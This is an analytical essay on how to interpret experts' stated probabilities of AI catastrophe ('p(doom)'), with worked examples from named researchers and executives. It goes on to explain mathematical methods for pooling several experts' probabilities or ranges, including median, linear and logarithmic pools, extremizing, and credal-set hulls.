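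The interviewer can also ask how likely it is that no catastrophe happens. If "10 to 20%" for catastrophe describes a credal set, the answer has to be 80 to 90%. If it is a rough report of one number, the answer should be close to that range. But a speaker who wants to warn people may be reluctant to say "there's an 80 to 90% chance we'll be fine", because it draws attention to the good outcome. The question works best late in the interview, when the speaker is less likely to remember the first answer and subtract it from 100. It doesn't help with "10 to 90%", because subtracting that range from 100 gives the same range.

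If the interviewer asks again a week later, the ends of a credal set should be roughly the same, while a single number should vary a little. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah, an AI safety researcher who was about 90% confident that things would go well, says he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day, but probably not 70% or 99%. Someone reciting a slogan is likely to repeat it word for word, so perfect repetition doesn't prove that the speaker has thought hard about the number.

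A speaker who really believes "10 to 90%" should also say "between 1 in 10 and 9 in 10" when asked for odds. If the speaker made the number up on the spot, asking for odds could produce a very different answer, as it did with the public's estimates of extinction risk.

Finally, if a statement reports a single number or a credal set, new evidence should change the number or both ends of the set, but a change of audience should not. If the statement expresses an attitude, the figure should change with the audience and not with the evidence. A speaker who gives two different figures isn't necessarily tailoring them to the audience, since Hinton can explain his two by how much he defers to other people in each.

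An expert can choose a starting probability on one basis and adjust it on another. Carl Feynman, a guest on Doom Debates, gave his p(doom) as 43%. He had picked 50% by feel, then moved it a few points at a time as news came in, and for a while it was in the 70s. He thinks the adjustments are easier to defend than the starting point. A listener could reasonably ignore the 43% and still learn something from knowing which news made him more worried.

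| Follow-up | Credal set | Rough report of one number | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | declines, or names a number without favouring it | gives one | gives one that suits the message, or none |
| Chance of no catastrophe | exact mirror image | approximate mirror image | may not match |
| Same question a week later | nearly the same range | varies by random error | same phrase |
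| Same question in odds | same range, converted | about the same number | could be anything |
| New evidence | both ends move | the number moves | no change unless the advice changes |
| New audience | no change | little change | may change |

Some speakers will fit two columns, because a rough number can also be a warning.

### Two people at 10 to 90%

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. A widely consulted online table of p(doom) figures gives his as 10 to 90%. The entry is based on an August 2022 essay in which he didn't give a probability of his own. He wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy" for people who were highly confident that an AI takeover would or wouldn't happen, meaning anyone who put the probability under 10% or over 90%.

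He was also writing about a "nearcast", a method he describes on his blog, Cold Takes, as discussing the situation that is easiest to visualise and closest to today, then asking how the picture changes if things turn out differently. In this nearcast, somebody develops transformative AI (AI that could drastically speed up science and technology) very soon. Karnofsky himself dropped this condition when he quoted his remark in a later essay, replacing "in this nearcast" with an ellipsis. He also said in that essay that it was unclear whether AI systems that defeated humanity would kill people or only stop them from interfering, so his range isn't for extinction.

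The 10% and the 90% are therefore limits on which opinions Karnofsky finds reasonable. They imply only that his own credence is somewhere in between. The attitude reading fits best, with overconfident people as the target. He evidently kept thinking about them, because the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) has a section on where he sees overconfidence among AI safety researchers.

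Karnofsky has since passed the best-guess test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he puts roughly 50/50 odds on things going well even if humanity stays reckless. This is weak evidence against reading his 2022 range of 10 to 90% as a credal set, because the event and the condition have changed since then, and people also say "50/50" when they have no idea.

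Jan Leike gave the same two numbers less than a year after Karnofsky's essay. The online table lists them without an event, date or condition. He may have been reporting his beliefs, or he may have been endorsing the same norm against overconfidence, perhaps without having read Karnofsky.

The evidence test could separate these possibilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike was optimistic because many developments over the previous few years had favoured alignment. Suppose those developments divided his odds of doom by three. If 10 to 90% was a credal set he reached by updating on them, his earlier range would have been 25 to 96%. If it was his way of saying "who knows?", he would have given the same range before them. Without an earlier answer from Leike, all three readings remain possible.

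### Two people at 5 to 50%

Scott Aaronson said his "5 to 50%" depended on the definition of doom, and his earlier statements support that reading. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he explained that he had once given about 2% for one particular scenario, in which a superintelligent AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, destroys humanity. He thought AI was far more likely to play some part in causing an existential catastrophe, because he expected people to use it for nearly everything. He wouldn't give a firm number for that without first settling what counts as a critical causal role.

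Aaronson is willing to give single numbers for some questions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, published in November 2026, Aaronson (2026) described how his confidence had changed in P≠NP, the conjecture that for some problems, checking a solution is fundamentally easier than finding one. His confidence fell from 97% (odds of 32 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) when AI systems refuted a related but stronger conjecture, then rose to 96% (24 to 1) when they proved an algebraic version of P≠NP.

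The contrast fits the idea that he has one number for each definition of doom, since P≠NP has an exact definition, unlike doom. But the contrast could also come from mathematicians having much better evidence about P≠NP. His earlier 2% is below the bottom of his new range, so either he no longer counts the paperclip scenario alone as a definition of doom, or he has become more worried since.

The 2% might look like a case of playing to an audience. Aaronson joked that he had arrived at it by taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane, about 50%, and what all his other friends would, about 0.1%. The arithmetic works:

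√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has the same range in the online table, but his comes from a 2011 LessWrong interview that asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg also began by saying it depended on definitions. He thought humanity would probably go extinct eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

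Legg fixed the event and the deadline himself and still gave a wide range. In the same interview he readily gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. TIME reports that he first made the 2028 prediction years before the interview, so he has also repeated this forecast over time. Since he is so comfortable giving numbers, he probably wasn't just being careless when he declined to narrow the range.

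Legg comes closest of these speakers to having a credal set. But he named two candidates, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", rather than the whole range between them, so he could also have had a second-order probability. If he thought the two were equally likely to be right, his credence would be 27.5%. Asking whether he leaned towards one of them would have helped to show which reading fits.

### Amodei's 10 to 25%

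Dario Amodei's range could easily be something that an editor assembled from remarks on different dates, since he has given several figures:

- In July 2023 he told a conference that his guess was that things would go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong, as Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported.
- By October 2023 he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" between 10% and 25%, according to Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023).
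- In September 2025 he gave 25% for things going "really, really badly" and 75% for them going "really, really well", after saying of p(doom), "I really hate that term" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) has the exchange).

He therefore seems to have given a range of 10 to 25% in 2023. The online table dates that range to 17 September 2025, when he gave the single figure of 25%. Axios instead reduced the earlier range to its top figure, reporting that he had been on record with 25% before.

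The rough-report reading fits Amodei well. He gives a single number when asked. His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely mediocre future, so he was probably dividing all outcomes into two groups. The log-odds midpoint of his 2023 range is 16%, and 25% is about 0.55 higher in log-odds. Paul Christiano's answers could move further than that from one day to the next, so the change is no evidence that Amodei has become more worried. Amodei also told the 2023 conference that it was up to the industry to make sure the bad outcome doesn't happen, so the number came with a recommendation.

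### Altman's zero and Yampolskiy's nines

Sam Altman probably said "greater than zero" because he didn't want to give a number. If he were describing his credal set, it would include every probability above zero, and no evidence could narrow a set that wide. He added that the risk was big enough to take seriously, which is more informative because it rules out one in a billion, for instance, if he wouldn't take a risk that small seriously. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had also answered "greater than zero" and called the risk worth researching carefully. Both answers are mainly recommendations, and either man could still have a private best guess.

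Roman Yampolskiy's range for the next hundred years, 99.9 to 99.999999%, looks like the most precise of all. It is only a tenth of a percentage point wide, whereas Leike's is 80 points wide. But the mirror question makes it look very different:

| | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of doom | 99.9% | 99.999999% |
| Probability of survival | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Odds against doom | 1 to 999 | 1 to 99,999,999 |

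The odds against doom at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 100,000, or 11.5 units in log-odds, compared with 4.4 for Leike's range. If there are 8 billion people and either everyone survives or nobody does, the expected number of survivors is 8 million at one end and 80 at the other.

Getting from the first end to the second would take evidence 100,000 times as probable in a doomed world as in a safe one. It's hard to imagine evidence about AI that strong, so the extra nines probably just emphasise that he is almost certain. He has also said 99.99%, which would fit if his figures are all rough reports of one very high probability. Asking him for the odds of survival would be a good test of this. Both ends lead to the same answer on whether to build superintelligence, though.

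### Seven answers in one column

The online table prints all these figures in a single column.

| Speaker | Printed figure | Event and conditions | Best-fitting reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI comes soon | attitude towards overconfidence |
| Leike | 10–90% | none given | undecided |
| Aaronson | 5–50% | several definitions of doom | one number per definition |
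| Legg | 5–50% | extinction within a year of human-level AI | credal set, or two candidate numbers |
| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilization | rough report of one number |
| Altman | >0% | none given | attitude |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9–99.999999% | doom within 100 years | near-certainty, with emphasis |

Karnofsky and Leike have identical printed figures, as do Aaronson and Legg, but identical figures don't necessarily mean agreement. Aaronson and Legg spoke 15 years apart about different events. The online table doesn't show the gap in time, because the date beside Legg's range is in May 2025, when an editor retrieved the old interview.

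The table keeps Karnofsky's sentence and Aaronson's caveat in footnotes, but readers can easily take the number without them. After Hubinger's post, the programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, looked up Amodei and reported a 10 to 25% probability of "something bad happening", a phrase broad enough to include a recession.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* has a better chart, which uses a different marker shape for each of four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. The chart quotes people who never gave a number in a separate band, where Altman arguably belongs. Globaia also converts dated forecasts into yearly risks, so a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year. Leike's range can't be converted this way because it has no date.

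### Four questions for an interviewer

1. **"What would count as doom, by when, and what are you assuming?"** If the range shrinks to one number, the speaker doesn't have a credal set for that event. If it stays just as wide, different definitions can't explain it. Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, did something similar when he interviewed the economist Noah Smith for a second time. He reminded Smith that his earlier 0.1% had been for total extinction, and Smith said that the collapse of civilization might have been 1%.

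2. **"Is that more or less likely than rolling a five or a six?"** The die has a 33% chance, which lies inside the ranges of Karnofsky, Leike, Aaronson and Legg. A firm "more" or "less" rules out a credal set as wide as the stated range. "I can't say, and I don't think they're equally likely either" rules out a single credence, unless the speaker has one and can't find it by introspection. For Amodei's range, the interviewer should ask about rolling a six.

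3. **"How likely is it that nothing of the kind happens?"** The interviewer should leave this until ten minutes after the first answer. If a speaker said 10 to 20% for doom and now says 50% for survival, that rules out a credal set with those limits and makes a rough report of one number unlikely. A matching answer rules out very little, since the speaker may have done the subtraction.

4. **"What could you learn this year that would halve your answer or double it?"** A specific reply rules out the idea that the number expresses only an attitude. "Nothing" doesn't settle the matter, because a very resilient credence would also be hard to move. Smith could answer a question like this. He had become more worried because he now expected extremely powerful AI to resemble a genie before it resembled a god, and he thought a genie was the more dangerous of the two.

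## Combining single probabilities from several experts

Suppose the interviewer asks five experts these questions, and each settles on a single probability for the same event and date. Their answers are 0.01%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 95%. Pooling means combining them into one probability, and the result depends heavily on the method.

The right method depends on what the result is for. A journalist may want a fair summary of what the group thinks, while a government deciding how much to spend on safety needs the probability supported by everything the experts know. Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish these aims in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, and the difference is clearest when everybody agrees. If five experts all say 10%, then 10% accurately summarises their views. But if they all started at 1% and each moved to 10% because of a different, independent piece of evidence, someone who knew all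 five pieces would be more than 99% sure of catastrophe.

### Three pooled figures

The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if their number is even. Here it is 20%.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights w that add up to 1:

pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, which is 34%.

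The logarithmic pool is a weighted average of the log-odds, converted back into a probability:

pooled log-odds = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Averaging log-odds with equal weights is equivalent to multiplying the n experts' odds together and taking the nth root, so people also call it the geometric mean of odds. The five answers have log-odds of −9.2, −2.9, −1.4, 0 and +2.9. Their average is −2.12, which converts back to a probability of 10.7%.

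The highest of the three figures is therefore more than three times the lowest, even with equal weights for everyone.

### One extreme answer

Changing or removing a single answer shows how the methods differ:

| Change | Median | Mean | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 34% | 10.7% |
| Drop the 0.01% | 35% | 42.5% | 41% |
| Replace 0.01% with 1% | 20% | 34% | 23% |
| Replace 0.01% with one in a million | 20% | 34% | 4.6% |
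| Replace 95% with 99.99% | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Drop the 95% | 12.5% | 19% | 3.3% |

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so it doesn't change if the highest answer becomes higher or the lowest becomes lower. Removing an expert can still change it, because that shifts the middle of the ranking.

With five experts, changing one answer by a percentage point changes the mean by a fifth of a point. Whether the most optimistic expert says 0.01% or 1% therefore changes the mean by less than 0.2 points. High answers matter much more, and the 95% alone accounts for 19 of the mean's 34 points. This is also why the means in the AI Impacts survey were two to three times the medians.

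When one of the five experts changes their estimate, the log-odds of the logarithmic pool change by a fifth as much as that expert's log-odds. The optimist's 0.01% is 9.2 units of log-odds below even odds, while the pessimist's 95% is only 2.9 units above, so the optimist moves the pool about three times as far as the pessimist does. Dropping the optimist raises the pooled probability from 10.7% to 41%.

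Whether this sensitivity is good depends on how the expert arrived at 0.01%. If the expert has a strong argument that catastrophe is nearly impossible, the mean gives that argument almost no weight. But people choose tiny probabilities carelessly. A change of format cut the public's typical estimate of AI extinction by a factor of 600,000. In the logarithmic pool, an expert who casually answers "one in a million" instead of "one in ten thousand" more than halves the result. An answer of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other four experts think, and some forecasters do answer zero when asked about extinction.

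### What each pool preserves

Experts often answer several related questions, and then the pooled answers should fit together. Suppose two experts both give doom a 50% chance but disagree about the form it would take:

| | Extinction | Other doom | No doom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Expert B | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool, one column at a time | 9% | 9% | 50% |
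| Logarithmic pool, all columns together | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The linear pool's answers add up to 100%, but pooling the log-odds of each column separately gives a total of 68%, which is incoherent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises the same objection with a three-expert example.

The last row uses the definition in Dietrich and List, which avoids the incoherence by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. But this gives a 22% probability of doom when both experts said 50%. If the questionnaire had asked only about doom, the logarithmic pool would have been 50%. The pooled risk of doom therefore depends on how finely the questionnaire divides doom into separate outcomes.

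The linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, has a property called marginalisation. Pooling the experts' complete opinions and then reading off the probability of one event gives the same result as pooling their opinions on that event alone. Medians lack this property. Suppose there are three mutually exclusive paths to catastrophe, and three experts each give 30% to a different path and 1% to each of the other two. The median for every path is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, though every expert puts the total at 32%.

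The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that all the experts see. For example, suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 50%. An AI incident then occurs that both consider nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic pool | 25%, then 75% | 50% and 90%, then 75% |
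| Linear pool | 30%, then 79% | 50% and 90%, then 70% |

With the logarithmic pool, it makes no difference whether an organiser combines the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. With the linear pool, an organiser who updates last year's average gets 79%, while one who surveys the experts again and averages their new answers gets 70%. Dietrich and List point out that somebody could influence the group's opinion under the linear pool by choosing when to release information.

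No standard pool has all these properties. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and independently Kevin McConway, proved around 1980 that only linear pools satisfy two conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- If all the experts have identical opinions, the pool has them too.

But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives one expert all the weight, so anyone who wants both conditions and external Bayesianity has to copy a single expert. The statistician Christian Genest worked out in the 1980s which pools are externally Bayesian. The best known are the logarithmic pools.

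Averaging can also create a correlation between events that every expert considers unrelated, a problem studied by Genest and Wagner. If one expert gives 10% to each of two unrelated disasters and another gives 50% to each, they put the chance of both happening at 1% and 25%, which averages 13%. But the average for each disaster is 30%, and two unrelated 30% risks would both happen only 9% of the time. Logarithmic pools can create such correlations too. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should always preserve independence that the experts agree on, since they may agree on it by accident.

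The conflict disappears for a single yes-or-no question, because the logarithmic pool then satisfies both conditions and is also externally Bayesian. The conflict returns when a survey asks about several causes or kinds of catastrophe, which gives the organisers a good reason to publish means. Someone who follows one question as news comes in has more reason to average log-odds.

### Independent evidence and the shared prior

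For a single yes-or-no question, every pool described so far gives a result between the lowest and highest answers. That result can be badly wrong if the experts know different things. Suppose one expert has studied alignment techniques and says 15%, and another has studied competition between AI companies and says 20%. To combine their evidence, we need to know what probability they started from.

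If both experts started at 50%, each has found reassuring evidence. The first expert's evidence divided the odds of catastrophe by 5.7, and the second's by 4. Applying both to even odds gives odds of 1 to 22.7, or a probability of 4.2%.

If both experts started at 1%, each has found alarming evidence. The first expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 17.5 and the second's by 24.75. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/99 by both factors gives odds of 4.4, or a probability of 81%.

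Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general formula for two experts with odds o₁ and o₂ and a shared prior probability π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

The last factor is there because each expert's odds already include the prior, and multiplying them would count it twice. The same two answers give very different results as the prior changes:

| Shared prior | 15% and 20% combine to |
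| --- | --- |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 4.2% |

With a prior of 15%, the first expert has learned nothing on balance, so the second expert's answer stands.

The formula requires both experts to be well calibrated and to have the same prior. Their evidence must also be independent given that doom is coming, and independent given that it isn't. AI researchers don't come close to meeting this last condition, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. Treating all five original answers as independent gives a combined probability of 0.0025% with a prior of 50%, 14% with a prior of 10%, and 99.96% with a prior of 1%. The first and last results aren't believable, but they show how much the answer depends on the prior, which isn't collected in surveys.

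Other situations require an average. Tammet and colleagues consider a question about "Cambridge" for which one source gives 30%, meaning the English city, and another gives 80%, meaning the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the right answer is the mean, 55%. Similarly, if one expert's figure assumes slow AI progress and another's assumes rapid progress, the law of total probability gives a linear pool, weighted by the chance of each scenario. If two experts instead report the same evidence, the logarithmic pool is exact, because it counts that evidence once.

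Tammet and colleagues also prove that for any two answers, the mean, the logarithmic pool and the formula with a 50% prior all fall on the same side of 50%, so someone who only wants to know whether an event is more likely than not can use any of them. But decisions about catastrophe usually depend on much lower probabilities. If two experts answer 15% and 20%, a precaution that costs 10% of the loss it prevents is worth buying according to the mean, which is 17.5%, but not according to the formula with a 50% prior, which gives 4.2%.

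### Extremizing

Most groups of experts share only some of their evidence. Extremizing roughly corrects for the evidence they don't share. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which multiplies the log-odds by the same number and moves the probability further from 50%. With an exponent of 1.5, the five experts' pooled log-odds go from −2.12 to −3.18, and the probability falls from 10.7% to 4.0%.

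*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. One reason is that random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best possible estimate is 99%, an error can lower someone's answer by 30 points but can't raise it by more than one, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and the average of log-odds arguably doesn't either.

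The other reason applies to all three. Forecasters know that they lack some information, so they sensibly stay closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. If different people lack different information, the group lacks less, so its pooled forecast should be further from 50% than a typical member's. If everyone has shrunk their log-odds to two-thirds of what they would otherwise be, an exponent of 1.5 undoes the shrinking.

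Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because no body of information would justify it. The logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds, and an exponent on the pool multiplies that average. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the right exponent depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. If n experts have identical evidence, the exponent should be 1. If they have independent evidence and a 50% prior, it should be n, because their log-odds should be added rather than averaged.

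Baron and colleagues estimated exponents from the first year of a forecasting tournament with nearly 2,000 participants. They used 80 two-option questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasts pooled | Best exponent | Squared error without it | Squared error with it |
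| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More expert half, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed extremizing too, so lopsided errors can't fully explain the need for it. The more expert half needed less extremizing, as we'd expect if experts are missing less information. The improvements would be somewhat smaller on new questions, because the exponents were fitted to the same data. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) developed a similar method with one adjustable parameter, using forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

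### Exponents for a question about doom

The exponents from that tournament may not suit p(doom), partly because the tournament's questions were open for 56 days on average and everyone soon learned the answers.

AI experts probably share more of their evidence than the tournament's forecasters did, and many have already adjusted their probabilities towards each other's. Both would be reasons to use a lower exponent. Baron and colleagues also expect less need for extremizing when the uncertainty is irreducible, meaning nobody has the missing information. Much of what will decide whether AI causes a catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so no expert can know it.

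The experts could also be overconfident. Baron and colleagues have found groups whose answers were so extreme that the best exponent was below 1. An analyst can check for this overconfidence on past questions, but not on extinction.

The most serious difficulty is the direction. The standard formula moves every probability away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that, more precisely, extremizing should move it away from the prior:

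extremized log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (pooled log-odds − prior log-odds)

An exponent of 1.5 turns the five experts' 10.7% into 4.0% with a prior of 50%, but into 29% with a prior of 1%. An analyst who extremizes p(doom) therefore has to decide whether the experts' evidence has mostly lowered or raised their estimates. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely by default should move 10.7% up, while someone who thinks a more intelligent species is dangerous by default may well want to move it down. Since the experts disagree about this, it seems better to leave their pooled figure alone, or to show the extremized result under both priors.

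### Comparisons on questions with answers

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who studies forecasting, tested these methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The table gives the average squared error, first with equal weights and then with more weight on recent forecasts:

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
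| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The logarithmic pool beat the median, which beat the mean. But accounting for how recent the forecasts were helped more than switching from the mean to the logarithmic pool.

For the last row, Sevilla used the exponent that the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived as the one that does best in the worst case. It approaches 1.73 for large groups, provided that each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. The prior of 36% is the share of the questions that turned out "yes". Sevilla acknowledges that using this share is partly cheating, since nobody could have known it in advance. The result is still good evidence that the prior matters,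 because the same exponent did worse (0.126 with equal weights) with a prior of 50%.

A poorly chosen exponent can make the combined forecast worse. In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, an exponent of 2.5 barely changed the squared error but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. On the 330 most recent questions in a related test, the three basic methods scored almost the same: 0.090 for the logarithmic pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean.

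Other studies also find small differences between the basic methods, and no method is consistently best. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single forecast by an AI system had an error of 0.1182, and pooling ten forecasts lowered it to 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean for groups of thirty forecasts.

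*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined AI models in 1,121 pairs. The mean did at least as well as both members of the pair 66% of the time, and the logarithmic pool 61%. With weights fitted to past results, these shares rose to 96% and 91%. Weights for p(doom) can't be fitted this way because there are no past results to use.

*Predicting replicability* pooled researchers' forecasts of whether published findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. The mean had the largest average error (0.422), the median did slightly better (0.412), and the share of forecasters who thought a study would replicate did best (0.390). However, the study measured absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, and a forecast of 100% has 0.40. The comparison therefore favours methods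 that produce more extreme forecasts.

These results are only a weak guide to pooling p(doom). On most forecasting questions, few answers are extreme, and when all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the logarithmic pool usually differ by at most three percentage points. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by many orders of magnitude, so the choice of method matters far more, and nobody can check which method is most accurate.

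### The spread behind a pooled figure

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how large the spread can be. Its 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, but their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. The 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%, and most of their answers were between 0.1% and near certainty. For extinction by 2030, their answers covered about ten orders of magnitude.

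One unusual person can then affect the result even in a large group. Suppose 87 forecasters say 0.38% and only the last one differs:

| Last forecaster says | Median | Mean | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.38% | 0.94% | 0.40% |
| One in a trillion | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.30% |

A single worried forecaster more than doubles the mean, and a single extremely confident optimist lowers the logarithmic pool by about a fifth.

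A pooled figure reported without the spread also hides disagreements that matter for decisions. Five experts who all say 10.7% have the same logarithmic pool as the five who range from 0.01% to 95%. If a precaution costs 30% of the loss it would prevent, everyone in the first group would advise against it, but two of the five in the second group would recommend it. It would also be worth asking the second group why they disagree, since the answer could change the pooled figure considerably.

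A useful report of the second group could therefore read "Five experts gave a median of 20%, with the middle half of answers between 5 and 50% and the full range from 0.01 to 95%", adding the mean or the logarithmic pool if a calculation needs one. With only five experts, it could instead list every answer.

The spread of the experts' probabilities shows how much they disagree, not how far off they might be. Experts who agree may all have made the same mistake. More discussion won't necessarily narrow the spread. The tournament's organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

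## Combining ranges from several experts

Pooling single probabilities requires one number from each expert, but some experts give only a range. For example, Leike gave 10 to 90%, Amodei 10 to 25% and Aaronson 5 to 50%. They had different events in mind, and Aaronson's range covers several definitions of doom, but to illustrate the arithmetic we assume they all meant the same event. The table shows their ranges combined in four ways, then does the same for two invented experts who disagree completely.

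| Rule | Leike, Amodei and Aaronson | Experts at 1 to 10% and 90 to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the ends | 8.3 to 55% | 45.5 to 54.5% |
| Average the log-odds of the ends | 8.0 to 59% | 23 to 77% |
| Convex hull | 5 to 90% | 1 to 99% |
| Intersection | 10 to 25% | empty |

The convex hull is the shortest range that contains all the others. The intersection contains only the numbers that every expert allows.

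### What each rule assumes

If each expert's range is a rough report of a single credence, averaging the ends makes sense because the mean of the three credences must lie between 8.3% and 55%. Their logarithmic pool must lie between 8.0% and 59%. Averaging the ends also works if the ranges are credal sets, since taking one probability from each set and averaging the three, in every possible combination, gives the same range of 8.3% to 55%.

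The averaged range can mislead when experts disagree. For the invented pair it is 45.5 to 54.5%, which looks precise but lies entirely outside both experts' ranges. One-sided statements can also distort the result. Adding Hubinger's "more than 10%", read as 10 to 100%, raises the top of the ordinary average to 66% and the top of the log-odds average to 100%, whatever the other three experts' estimates are.

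The hull suits credal sets if the aim is to include every expert's view. It depends only on the lowest and highest ends of the ranges, so Amodei could have given any range between 5% and 90% without changing the result.

The intersection is right if every range is certain to contain the correct answer. If one witness knows that a fire started after nine o'clock and another knows that it started before ten, it started between nine and ten. But experts on AI aren't that reliable, and the rule gives the most weight to whoever sounds most certain. Here the result is Amodei's range, and it would still have been his range if he had said "24 to 25%". The intersection can also be empty when people barely disagree, as with Hinton's 10 to 20% and Amodei's later 25%. A looser rule keeps the numbers that at least two of the three men allow, which are 10 to 50%.

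None of these rules suits a range that only expresses an attitude. If Leike's range is of this kind, it seems best to leave it out. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends of the other two ranges separately then gives 7.5 to 37.5%.

### A set as common ground

The hull has the most developed theory behind it. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana question whether a group's opinion has to be a single probability. They start with experts who each have a single probability, and represent the group by the hull, the set containing every expert's probability function and all weighted averages of them. If one expert gives 10% and another 50%, the group's range is 10 to 50%. For experts who have ranges themselves, they suggest taking the hull of all the sets but leave the details to later work.

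Their argument relies on Isaac Levi's distinction between two kinds of consensus. People can agree at the end of an inquiry, once the evidence has settled the matter, or find common ground at the start by suspending judgement on whatever they dispute. If one detective suspects the cook and another suspects the butler, they can begin by agreeing that it was one of the two. If one expert says 10% and another says 50%, pooling their estimates into 30% produces neither kind of consensus, because no evidence has settled the question and neither expert believes 30%.

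A pooled set also has a combination of properties that no single-number pool has unless it copies one expert. The table is for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Pooled set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps an opinion that all the experts share | yes | yes | yes |
| The result for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | yes | no | yes |
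| Pooling before or after shared evidence gives the same result | no | yes | yes |
| If every expert thinks two events are unrelated, learning of one leaves the result for the other unchanged | no | no | yes |

Suppose the experts at 10% and 50% learn of an incident that both consider nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Updating their pooled range of 10 to 50% gives 50 to 90%. If each expert updates before pooling, they move to 50% and 90%, which gives the same range. The two ranges match only if the experts agree on how strong the evidence is, which AI experts often don't. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to some other ways of revising beliefs.

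The last row of the table is true of the group's range but not of every probability function in the set. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two unrelated disasters and the other gives 50% to each. If the first disaster happens, the group's range for the second stays at 10 to 50%. But the set also contains the equal-weight average of the two experts, and its probability for the second disaster rises from 30% to 43%. This doesn't happen if the set contains only the experts' own functions, without the averages.

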